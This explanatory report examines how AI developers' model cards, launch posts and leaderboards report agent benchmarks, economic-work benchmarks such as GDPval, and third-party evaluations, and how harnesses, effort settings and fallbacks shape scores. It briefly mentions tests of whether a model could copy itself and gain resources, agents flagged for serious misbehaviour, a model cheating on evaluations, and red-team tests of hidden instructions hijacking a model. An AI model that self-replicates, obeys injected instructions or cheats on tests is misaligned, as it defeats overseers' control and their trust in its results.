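# How frontier AI model cards report agent-task, economic and third-party evaluations

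## What model cards are and where companies publish agent results

A model card is a document in which a developer describes how it trained an AI model, what the model is meant for, how it did on tests and where it falls short. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a longer version called a system card, which also covers the safeguards around the finished product and the risks of releasing it. On release day, the company usually also announces the model in a launch post on its website, which often includes test results that the card lacks. A model working as an agent carries out a long task by itself with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Anyone who wants to know how well a new model does this has to start with these documents, because the developer tests the model before the public can use it.

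Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they posted in 2018 and presented at a conference in 2019. They wanted each trained model to come with a short document that gave separate test results for different groups of people, because a good average can hide bad performance for one group. Their examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores how toxic an online comment is. Each model assigned a label or a number to its input, and a page or two was enough to describe it.

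A chatbot with tools takes longer to describe than a model alone. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the grounds that risk arises across the whole chain of data, model and product, so a document about only the model misses some of it. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights (the numbers that training produces), but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Mythos scores 60.9% on a test of tasks in a computer terminal and Fable scores 55.8%, presumably because of the safeguards.

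OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, already included an outside test of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The team that ran the test later became METR, a nonprofit that evaluates how well AI systems act on their own. Cards have since become much longer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* described Anthropic's late-2025 card for that model as a 150-page book. The Fable 5.1 card of September 2026 has more than 210 pages. About 50 of them cover alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), and about 40 cover capabilities. Other chapters cover cybersecurity, harmful requests and the model's own welfare.

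Anthropic has also moved its capability results, which include agent scores, toward the back of its system cards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, puts them in chapter 2, before the safety tests. By September they were in chapter 8.

### Kinds of test

In an agentic evaluation, a model uses tools over many steps to finish a task. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which both Anthropic and OpenAI report, has 66 command-line tasks in areas such as computational biology, physics simulation and GPU performance. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 each task 15 times, and the 55.8% above is the average over those 990 attempts.

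To attempt the task, the model needed a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic used its own coding product, Claude Code, and set effort, which controls how much a model reasons before and during a task, to the maximum. Such choices are part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, and they can change a score substantially. On a test of reading specialised charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when it could crop the images and run code.

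An economic benchmark tests models on work that people are paid to do. GDPval-AA v2, for example, uses 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval collection, spanning 44 occupations. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gives each model a command line and a web browser, and the model has to produce a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Models are scored through blind comparisons between the work of two models, and the wins and losses are converted into an Elo rating, as in chess. Anthropic reports 1853 for Fable 5.1 and 1711 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the standard chess formula, a 142-point lead means winning about 69% of the comparisons, but the ratings don't measure how much of the work was good enough for an employer to use. GDPval-AA is also an agentic evaluation, and the two categories overlap in most recent cards.

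A third-party evaluation is a test that an organisation other than the developer runs, before or after release, though the developer may influence the published text. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access and five tasks. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording, which appears in Anthropic's card and on METR's website.

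The tested model may also differ from the released one. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, at many points during training. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says that its results come from the final checkpoints unless otherwise specified, but also that it has outside evaluators test different iterations, with and without training against harmful answers. A careful reader therefore checks which version an outside evaluator tested.

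METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR measures task length by the time a human expert would need, and predicts the success rate with a statistical fit. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours should finish about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours. The time horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes.

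AI companies do much of this testing to see whether a new model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their safety frameworks require stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A test stops being useful for such decisions once it is saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them or show an upper limit on their ability. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher.

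### Anthropic's card and OpenAI's launch post

Chapter 8 of the Fable 5.1 card begins with a summary table that compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The chapter covers coding-agent tests first, including Terminal-Bench. Later it covers OSWorld 2.0, in which the model operates a Linux desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The section "Real-world professional tasks" has six tests, including GDPval-AA v2, AutomationBench and a legal benchmark of more than 1,200 assignments. Most tests get at least a paragraph, which often gives the number of trials, the effort setting and any departure from the official version.

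Some agent results appear outside the capabilities chapter. Anthropic puts the evidence on whether the model could automate AI research in chapter 2, with its risk assessments, because that evidence bears on a capability threshold. The chapter includes an internal test in which the model must diagnose real engineering faults at Anthropic. METR's findings follow a few pages later, in section 2.3.6, and are not repeated in the capabilities chapter. The public agent benchmarks start about 125 pages further on.

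Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. The exceptions in chapter 8 are easy to overlook because they look like the other results. The coding company Cursor measured and reported the scores on its own benchmark, and the company Proximal ran FrontierSWE v2, a set of engineering tasks on which the strongest models often work for nearly 20 hours. These results come from outside Anthropic, but both companies were measuring capability and were not tasked with looking for danger.

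Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the new model card has the same layout. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card by section number, and METR's report is again in section 2.3.6. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, are in section 6.5.7, in the chapter on alignment.

A model card's executive summary can leave out qualifications that appear in the full text. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives Anthropic's judgement that the model remains far from substituting for the company's researchers and engineers, and adds in one sentence that external testing was consistent with this. In the full text, METR explains that it collected evidence about AI research ability and did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.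 The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the summary could think that an outsider had certified that judgement.

OpenAI divides its material differently. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with a change log of dated edits since publication, then gives a seven-point safety overview covering topics such as cyber capability, resistance to misuse, alignment and monitoring. The card discusses agents early, as a source of risk. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, a company that probes AI systems by attacking them, worked with OpenAI to test whether hidden instructions in outside content could hijack the model.

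Tests like these are agentic because the model takes actions, but they measure whether it acts safely. A high score is not evidence that the model can finish a long job. The same applies to Anthropic's "Agentic safety" chapter.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results for finished work. It has separate tables for computer use, professional work and coding, with columns for rival models. Astra scores 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 55.8% for Fable 5.1, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, against 31.4%. Several rows are internal tests on database migration, design and data science, which nobody outside OpenAI can rerun. TechRepublic pointed out in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* that the post does not include GDPval, OpenAI's own economic benchmark.

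OpenAI describes its method in the small print under the tables. Each score is the highest at any effort setting, and OpenAI ran its models in a research environment or through its API (the interface for programmers), so ordinary ChatGPT may behave slightly differently. Anthropic gives much more detail in chapter 8, with a paragraph or more on each test.

The post also includes statements from people outside the company, which vary in strength as evidence. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's test of unfamiliar game-like environments. The customers who praise Astra elsewhere in the post mostly describe their impressions or their own unpublished tests.

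Each company also publishes its rivals' scores, so one model can have different results in different documents. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 gets 75.4% in Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and 70.2% in OpenAI's post. The scores differ because the companies ran the test differently, not because either made a mistake. OpenAI used the official settings on a subset of tasks that works without internet access, while Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading, according to a footnote. People can easily leave out that footnote when they copy the score into a chart.

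Anthropic also has launch posts. Its headline scores appear in both the posts and the model cards, but its methods are mainly in the cards. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, in its opening paragraphs and refers readers to the card for the full details of the safety evaluation. The benchmark table from that launch includes both agent tests and GDPval-AA.

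### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Google splits its reporting between two documents. For Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it published a model card with benchmark scores and a separate Frontier Safety Framework report, which assessed the model against the capability thresholds in its safety policy. Anyone who reads only the model card gets the agent scores but little of the evidence about dangerous abilities. The two documents also gave less detail than Anthropic's 150-page one. Mowshowitz called Google's account of its tests a brief overview and complained that it often mentioned a test without giving the result, a complaint he made less often about Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, he also found OpenAI's card for that model stingy after reading two of Anthropic's.

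Sidhpurwala and colleagues counted 22 Meta system cards in 2025, but most of them explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show, and have little to do with testing frontier models. Meta has separate cards for its recent language models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards from nine developers, lists three of these, the newest for Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026. The index has one xAI card, for Grok 4.6 in August. It also includes cards from the Chinese developers Moonshot AI, for Kimi K3 in July, and DeepSeek, for V4-Pro in August. A developer can publish a card without including agent scores or having an outsider test the model.

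Public leaderboards fill part of the gap, because their owners run the same tests on models from many companies. Artificial Analysis runs one such leaderboard, and its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives the model's score on an index that combines ten evaluations, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, GDPval-AA and a version of AutomationBench. Opus 5.5 scores 58 on version 4.3.2 of the index, first among 212 comparable models. OpenAI's launch post lists Google's much cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash at 58.7, but on version 4.1.1, so a reader who compared the two scores directly would wrongly conclude that the models were level.

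The table lists where each kind of result appears for the companies with the clearest division between documents.

| Company | Document | Agent, economic and outside results in it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card, Claude Fable 5.1 | Agent and economic scores in chapter 8; METR's findings in section 2.3.6 |
| Anthropic | Launch post, Claude Opus 5.5 | Headline agent and economic scores; names of outside evaluators |
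| OpenAI | System card, GPT-6 Astra | Tests of how safely agents behave; outside test with Gray Swan |
| OpenAI | Launch post, GPT-6 Astra | Agent and professional-work scores; ARC Prize's comment and Artificial Analysis' indexes |
| Google | Model card, Gemini 3 Pro | Benchmark scores, including agent tests |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework report, Gemini 3 Pro | Results against capability thresholds |

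### Who reads the documents

The developer is the first to use its own results. Anthropic writes that outside evaluators' input contributes to its risk determinations and launch decision. According to the Fable 5.1 card, the company decided that the model stays below the threshold for automating AI research and gets the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The card is also part of how the company complies with laws in California and the European Union.

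Buyers want a model card to help them choose a model and decide how far to trust it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat explain that an organisation can use the evaluation results to judge where in a process a person must check the system's work, and the list of known weaknesses to decide what extra controls to build. They also warn that cards have no standard structure, which makes products hard to compare.

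Many buyers probably choose a model without ever opening its card. They see the launch table in the press, next to a price. Franzen (2026) wrote *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* for that audience at the technology site VentureBeat. He named the coding and knowledge-work benchmarks on which the model did well, noted that Fable 5.1 costs 150% more, and listed the prices of dozens of competing models. In his view, developers increasingly compete on useful work per dollar. A benchmark average is a weak guide to that, since a buyer's own tasks may look nothing like the 66 in Terminal-Bench, but it is often the only figure available on launch day.

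Researchers and critics read the cards to check the developer's reasoning. Free Systems made its index so that people could compare models and find gaps in what companies report. Its entry for Astra cautions that the model's tests on business processes "still leave substantial work unfinished", a point the launch post does not dwell on. In his review of the Fable 5.2 card, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decisions on biological weapons and, tentatively, on misalignment, but rejected its decision on the automation of AI research. He could publish that argument two days after the launch because the card gave the evidence as well as the conclusion.

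## How an agent-task score is produced and what the card must say about it

Besides the model, an agent score depends on the choice of tasks, harness, effort setting, and limits on time and tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), as well as how many attempts are run and how they are graded and averaged. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two correct but different scores for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test, 62.7% and 99.9%. The foundation's account, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives enough detail to trace both scores from the tasks to OpenAI's launch table.

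### Tasks and grading

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test, a set of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. The model must find out what its moves do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, so the text a model was trained on should help it little. There are 135 games, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*.

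Anyone can play 25 of the games online, and developers can practise on them. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize reserves a "semi-private" set for its leaderboard of commercial models. The foundation has to send these games to the developer's servers to run the model, so it requires the developer to keep no data, but it accepts that some games may still leak over time. It keeps a third set for its own competition and lets very few people see it. The score depends on which set is used. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol got 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games.

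The percentage is easy to misread because it measures efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. A model loses credit if it needs many more moves than the baseline. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public set.

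OpenAI's launch post for Astra states neither the task set nor the scoring rule in its ARC-AGI-3 row. Its row for OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a Linux desktop, gives a dated version, the offline subset and the words "partial score". Because a model gets credit for doing part of a task, Astra's 72.6% is not the share of tasks it finished. The post does not give that share, which an office would need if it wanted to hand over a whole job.

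Other tests need a judge. For instance, people rate the results in Artificial Analysis' test of interactive 3D scenes. Evaluators also have to decide how to score an attempt in which the model cheated.

### What the adapter changed

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to send it whatever it needs from the work so far. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

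OpenAI turned on two settings in its API. The first kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. The second, compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI attributes the gain to Sol no longer having to work out the game afresh at every turn, and the drop in tokens is consistent with that.

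ARC Prize now recognises two official conditions. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The provider adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra means the same two settings. ARC Prize ran Astra under both conditions at six effort levels on the semi-private games, and priced each run at OpenAI's public rates.

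| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

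EconoTimes noticed that the two famous figures come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort on both harnesses, the adapter adds 36 points and cuts the cost by a third. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than on the standard harness at maximum effort, so memory mattered far more than the effort setting in this test.

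OpenAI put the higher figure in the first paragraphs of its launch post, which says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and never mentions 62.7%. A footnote discloses that OpenAI used its own harness with two changed settings, but the table puts that 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol without noting that Sol's score comes from the standard harness. TNW, which admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the pair, gives 62.7% and 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had also published the 38.3% for Sol five weeks earlier, so it knew that the two settings alone could produce a large part of such a gap, although that score came from the public games.

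Claude Opus 5's score of 30.2% in the table may depend just as much on the harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built.

OpenAI's next model repeated the pattern in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, states in his opening lines that the model reached 100% only with a special setup. The test is saturated with the adapter, but scores on the standard harness still separate the two models, with a gain of almost eight points in under three months.

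### Tuned or common harness

OpenAI argues for using its own settings because customers get them. It trains its models to reason in private before they act, keeps that reasoning in the conversation, and runs ChatGPT and its coding product Codex the same way. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the model in a state that few customers would choose. OpenAI also had reason to doubt the low scores, since Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed but could hardly play simple two-dimensional puzzles. For someone deciding whether to buy access to Astra, 99.9% is probably the more useful number.

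ARC Prize wants the standard harness because it allows companies to be compared. The interface gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game, and the foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with that. If every company used its own harness, a ranking would partly measure how much engineering each had put in. The technology blog Noqta reports that in ARC Prize's own testing, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another with a harness built around particular public games.

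By Noqta's account, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, rules out harnesses made to solve the benchmark but allows general API settings that any customer can use, provided that the settings and the cost are public. OpenAI's two settings meet this rule. OpenAI sells them along with the model, so TNW overstates the problem when it objects that an assembled system earned the 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model.

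The common harness can also favor some models over others. When it deletes a model's earlier reasoning, the score drops more for a model trained to rely on that reasoning than for one that writes good notes. Whether that is unfair depends on whether note-taking counts as part of the ability being tested. Both scores are useful, and ARC Prize now publishes them side by side with labels. OpenAI's mistake was putting results from different harnesses in one row of its table.

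A harness can also add tools. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. Astra built a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and for predicting guards' movements. ARC Prize warns that such results reflect the model and its tools together, and that its human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad.

The instructions in a harness matter too. For FrontierCode, a coding test, OpenAI told Astra in an extra message to avoid needless test files and follow the conventions of the codebase. OpenAI says it did not optimise the message for the test and that Codex uses a similar one. The footnote disclosing the message is attached only to Astra's scores, so the other models in the row may have worked without that advice. On the main version of the test, Astra scores 5.8 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and no higher than the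 best Claude model.

### Effort, limits and cost

OpenAI usually reports the best score from any effort setting, and its ARC-AGI-3 result is an example. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that a draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6%, while the published post gave a figure above 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. The post also says that Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but that result comes from the maximum-effort run, so the post combines results from two different settings.

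Taking the best of several runs raises a score even when effort makes no difference, because one run is usually luckier than the rest. Here the other five adapter runs average 98.0%, so the bias is small. It could be several points on a harder test with noisier results.

A single card can also use different effort settings for different tests. In the August 2026 card for an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, which most people use, and capability tests at maximum effort, to find the upper limit. Each choice makes sense, but the tests did not establish that the model has both the reported safety and the reported capability at any one setting.

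Limits on time and steps can matter as much as effort. OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, from 20 recent vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% with a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. OpenAI reports the lower score in the table and attributes it to the limit in a footnote. On the related ExploitGym, OpenAI removed a six-hour limit for its own models and says this had little effect because they are fast. The table itself doesn't show either limit.

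Developers report costs less often. Astra's launch post gives the token price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, but not the cost of any benchmark run. The token price is a poor substitute because models use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Astra's token price was two and a half times Sol's, yet at maximum effort it cost only 75% more per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, as TNW reports. In the ARC-AGI-3 table, the maximum-effort run was the cheapest of the six on the standard harness, presumably because a model that thinks harder about each move wastes fewer moves.

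ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus small bonuses for finishing. Astra's cheapest run would have cost more than $150 a game even if the semi-private set contained all 110 non-public games. ARC Prize points out that most of the human fee covered people's time and willingness to come, so the difference in price doesn't measure how efficiently people and models think.

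OpenAI reports task times for OSWorld 2.0. In simulations, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task to reach 72.6%, and Sol took about 75 minutes to reach 65.7%. Saving about 35 minutes per task may matter more than scoring about seven points higher to someone who is paying a worker to wait or needs an answer before a meeting.

By November, OpenAI's graphs included price. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch post for its next models, promises better results with fewer output tokens. Mowshowitz lists nine benchmarks in the post's graphs and writes that on most of them the best Claude scores are similar to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reach any given score much more cheaply. He also suspects OpenAI was somewhat selective in what it showed, since the first graph shows Claude Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting for no obvious reason.

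Independent figures partly support OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that OpenAI's models make up most of the frontier of score against cost per task, meaning that few rivals offer a better score for the same money. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost. Fable 5.2 scored highest, but Mowshowitz notes that its lead disappears one effort setting lower, where the top models tie at 62.

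### Attempts and error bars

The foundation's policy is to use a single run rather than an average. Money is an obvious reason, since the twelve runs in the table come to about $358,000 at retail prices. The policy also caps each run at $10,000, and every Astra run exceeded that. With one run per setting, nobody can tell which of the smaller differences are real. On the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort. Low effort may really have reduced the score, or one of the runs may have been unusually good or bad.

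Repeated attempts make a score's uncertainty measurable. Fable 5.1's 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, is an average over 990 attempts. The standard error, which is how much the average would typically vary if the test were repeated, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a success rate p and n independent attempts. Here that gives 1.6 points, which is an upper limit because tasks that the model always passes or always fails add no randomness. With a single attempt at each task, the limit would have been 6.1 points.

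OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra, a lead of 2.1 points, but does not say how many attempts it made. With one pass-or-fail attempt at each of the 66 tasks, the closest possible score is 57.6%, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or used a different number of tasks. Unless it made many more attempts than Anthropic, the lead could be chance. More attempts would settle which model is better at these 66 tasks, but would be less help in judging terminal work in general, because 66 tasks is a small sample.

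A score also depends on whether it counts one attempt or the best of several. On SRE-Bench, which asks a model to work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI states both figures in the text and puts the lower one in the table. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the four answers is right.

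Astra's launch post lists 40 rows of benchmark scores without any error bars, numbers of attempts or costs. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. By that standard, the models are effectively tied in much of the table. On the coding test DeepSWE, for example, Astra scored 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.7%.

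The system card does not always supply the missing information. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini interviewed, found that it gives barely any details of OpenAI's internal test for hallucination (making things up) and omits the number of test items. Without that number, an outsider cannot calculate even a rough margin of error. Anthropic's paragraph on Terminal-Bench gives the number of tasks and attempts, so readers can calculate one.

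An error bar would not show every problem, because repeating an evaluation with the same mistake makes the result more precise but still wrong. On September 22, OpenAI revised the system card's results for Astra on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had run the evaluations with a wrong configuration.

### One agent or several

A harness can let a model start copies of itself, called subagents, and give each a part of the job. One subagent might search a codebase while another tries a fix and a third runs the tests. This can raise the score because the copies work in parallel, keep separate histories and can check each other's work. It also uses more tokens, and the score measures how well the copies perform together.

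A score for GPT-5.6 Sol working alone on Terminal-Bench 2.1 should not share a column with a score for Sol directing several subagents. The team score fairly describes a product that works this way, but a card that compares it with another company's single agent needs to give at least the number of subagents and the total cost. OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 has no footnote, so readers can't tell from it whether Astra worked alone.

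### Safeguards and fallback

A test of a Claude model with strong safeguards may measure two models at once. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. Evaluators using the API got a refusal and could either send the prompt to Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes what happened when outside organisations tried to test the model.

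Artificial Analysis kept the fallback answers, which were used for about 8% of tasks in its index, and Fable 5 came first. Vals AI, another testing company, published results both ways. Over its whole index, Fable 5 scored 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. An average over many subjects can hide the fact that a model is close to useless in one of them. A biologist would learn more from the GPQA Diamond score with refusals counted as failures, and more still from the refusal rate, which Vals AI put at nearly 100% for biology and cybersecurity questions.

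Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, was harder to score because the switch between models could happen in the middle of a task. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. On tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With the mixed tasks included, the figures were 22.0% and 24.0%. Leaving out the mixed tasks gives something closer to a comparison of the models, while including them is closer to what a customer would have experienced that week. Anthropic could adjust the classifiers at any time, which would make the figures with mixed tasks out of date even if the model had not changed.

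ARC Prize did not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation would not share its unpublished games on those terms. A missing score in a table may therefore be unrelated to the model's performance.

OpenAI handled Fable's refusals in three ways in its launch post. On HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 answered when Fable 5.1 refused. On three life-science tests, OpenAI left the Fable models out because they refused most of the questions. On ExploitGym and ScreenSpot-Pro, the scores under Fable's name come from the less restricted Mythos. The footnotes explain all this, but a reader who looks only at the column headings would assume that each column describes one product.

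### Rivals' scores

Companies seldom run their competitors' models on every test. OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, according to Forlini. Copying a score takes less work than running the test, and a company has more reason to tune a harness well for its own model than for a competitor's. The disadvantage is that the copied score and the developer's own score then come from different tests with the same name.

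In its launch post, OpenAI chose Claude scores differently from one benchmark to the next. For OSWorld 2.0, it used results reproduced by the benchmark's creators instead of the scores in Anthropic's card. For BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, it kept Claude scores that reflect three modifications described in Anthropic's card. It ran HealthBench Professional on the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Each decision is defensible and has a footnote, but readers have to check them row by row.

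The Terminal-Bench 4.0 row has no such note. OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 matches the one in Anthropic's card, so it probably came from there. If so, the row compares Fable 5.1's average score in Claude Code with Astra's best result at any effort level, in a harness that OpenAI does not name. The choice of Claude model matters even more, because Mythos 5.1 scores three points higher than Astra, but OpenAI's table includes only the Fable score and puts Astra first.

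## How cards report economically valuable work

A program can check whether a Terminal-Bench task ended in the right state. Most office work has no such check, since two good market reports may share hardly a sentence. An economic benchmark therefore needs a judge and a standard, and the choice of each greatly affects the score. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that the best scores on three such benchmarks ranged from 4% to 74% in February 2026.

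| Benchmark | Developer | Tasks | Average time for a person | Judge | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | OpenAI | 1,320 (220 public) | 7 hours | Human experts | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | 480 (all public) | 2 hours | Language model | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | 240 (10 public) | 29 hours | Human experts | 4% |

### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval, named after gross domestic product, to cover a wide range of computer work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the five occupations in each sector with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. GPT-4o classified each task as digital or non-digital, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by importance and frequency. Retail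 trade supplied only four occupations, so the total is 44, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The full list, in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), includes lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also concierges, pharmacists and private detectives.

The GDPval score covers less work than the list of occupations suggests. The list includes registered nurses, but GDPval excludes physical work, so a nursing task is something such as a care plan. Each occupation also has the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much as software developers. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of the $3 trillion worth of work.

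Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. OpenAI published five per occupation, 220 in total, and most outside testers use these. In one, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, the model is the sound technician for a touring band and has to draw a one-page stage plan for five musicians, with icons for the amplifiers, microphones and monitors, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Other tasks call for a price quote in a spreadsheet or a report on an insurance claim.

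To grade a result, an expert from the same occupation looks at the request, the reference files and at least two unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks the work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. For its first charts, OpenAI ran each model three times on each public task and had three people grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Some doubt remains, because two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Experts could also sometimes guess which model had produced the work, because OpenAI's models tended to use em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

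In that first round, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Ties, which this figure includes, can matter a lot. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had 60% wins and 14% ties, while GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort had 50% wins and 21% ties, so the gap between them shrinks from ten points to three when ties are counted. The public leaderboard, from which Epoch AI takes its GDPval results, gives results with and without ties. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties because some of the professionals' work leaves little room for improvement. Counting ties also suits an employer who only needs work as good as a professional's.

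OpenAI's post gives two different figures for the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Performance more than doubled according to the text and more than tripled according to a caption. The difference may be that only one figure counts ties, but the post doesn't explain it.

A model can lose on GDPval for reasons as trivial as formatting. Experts most often rejected work by Claude, Gemini and Grok because it did not follow the instructions, but GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and view its files as images before submitting them. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five points. OpenAI also raised the score of an experimental version of GPT-5 with extra training. OpenAI owns the benchmark and can train towards it, which is a good reason to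 want results from someone else.

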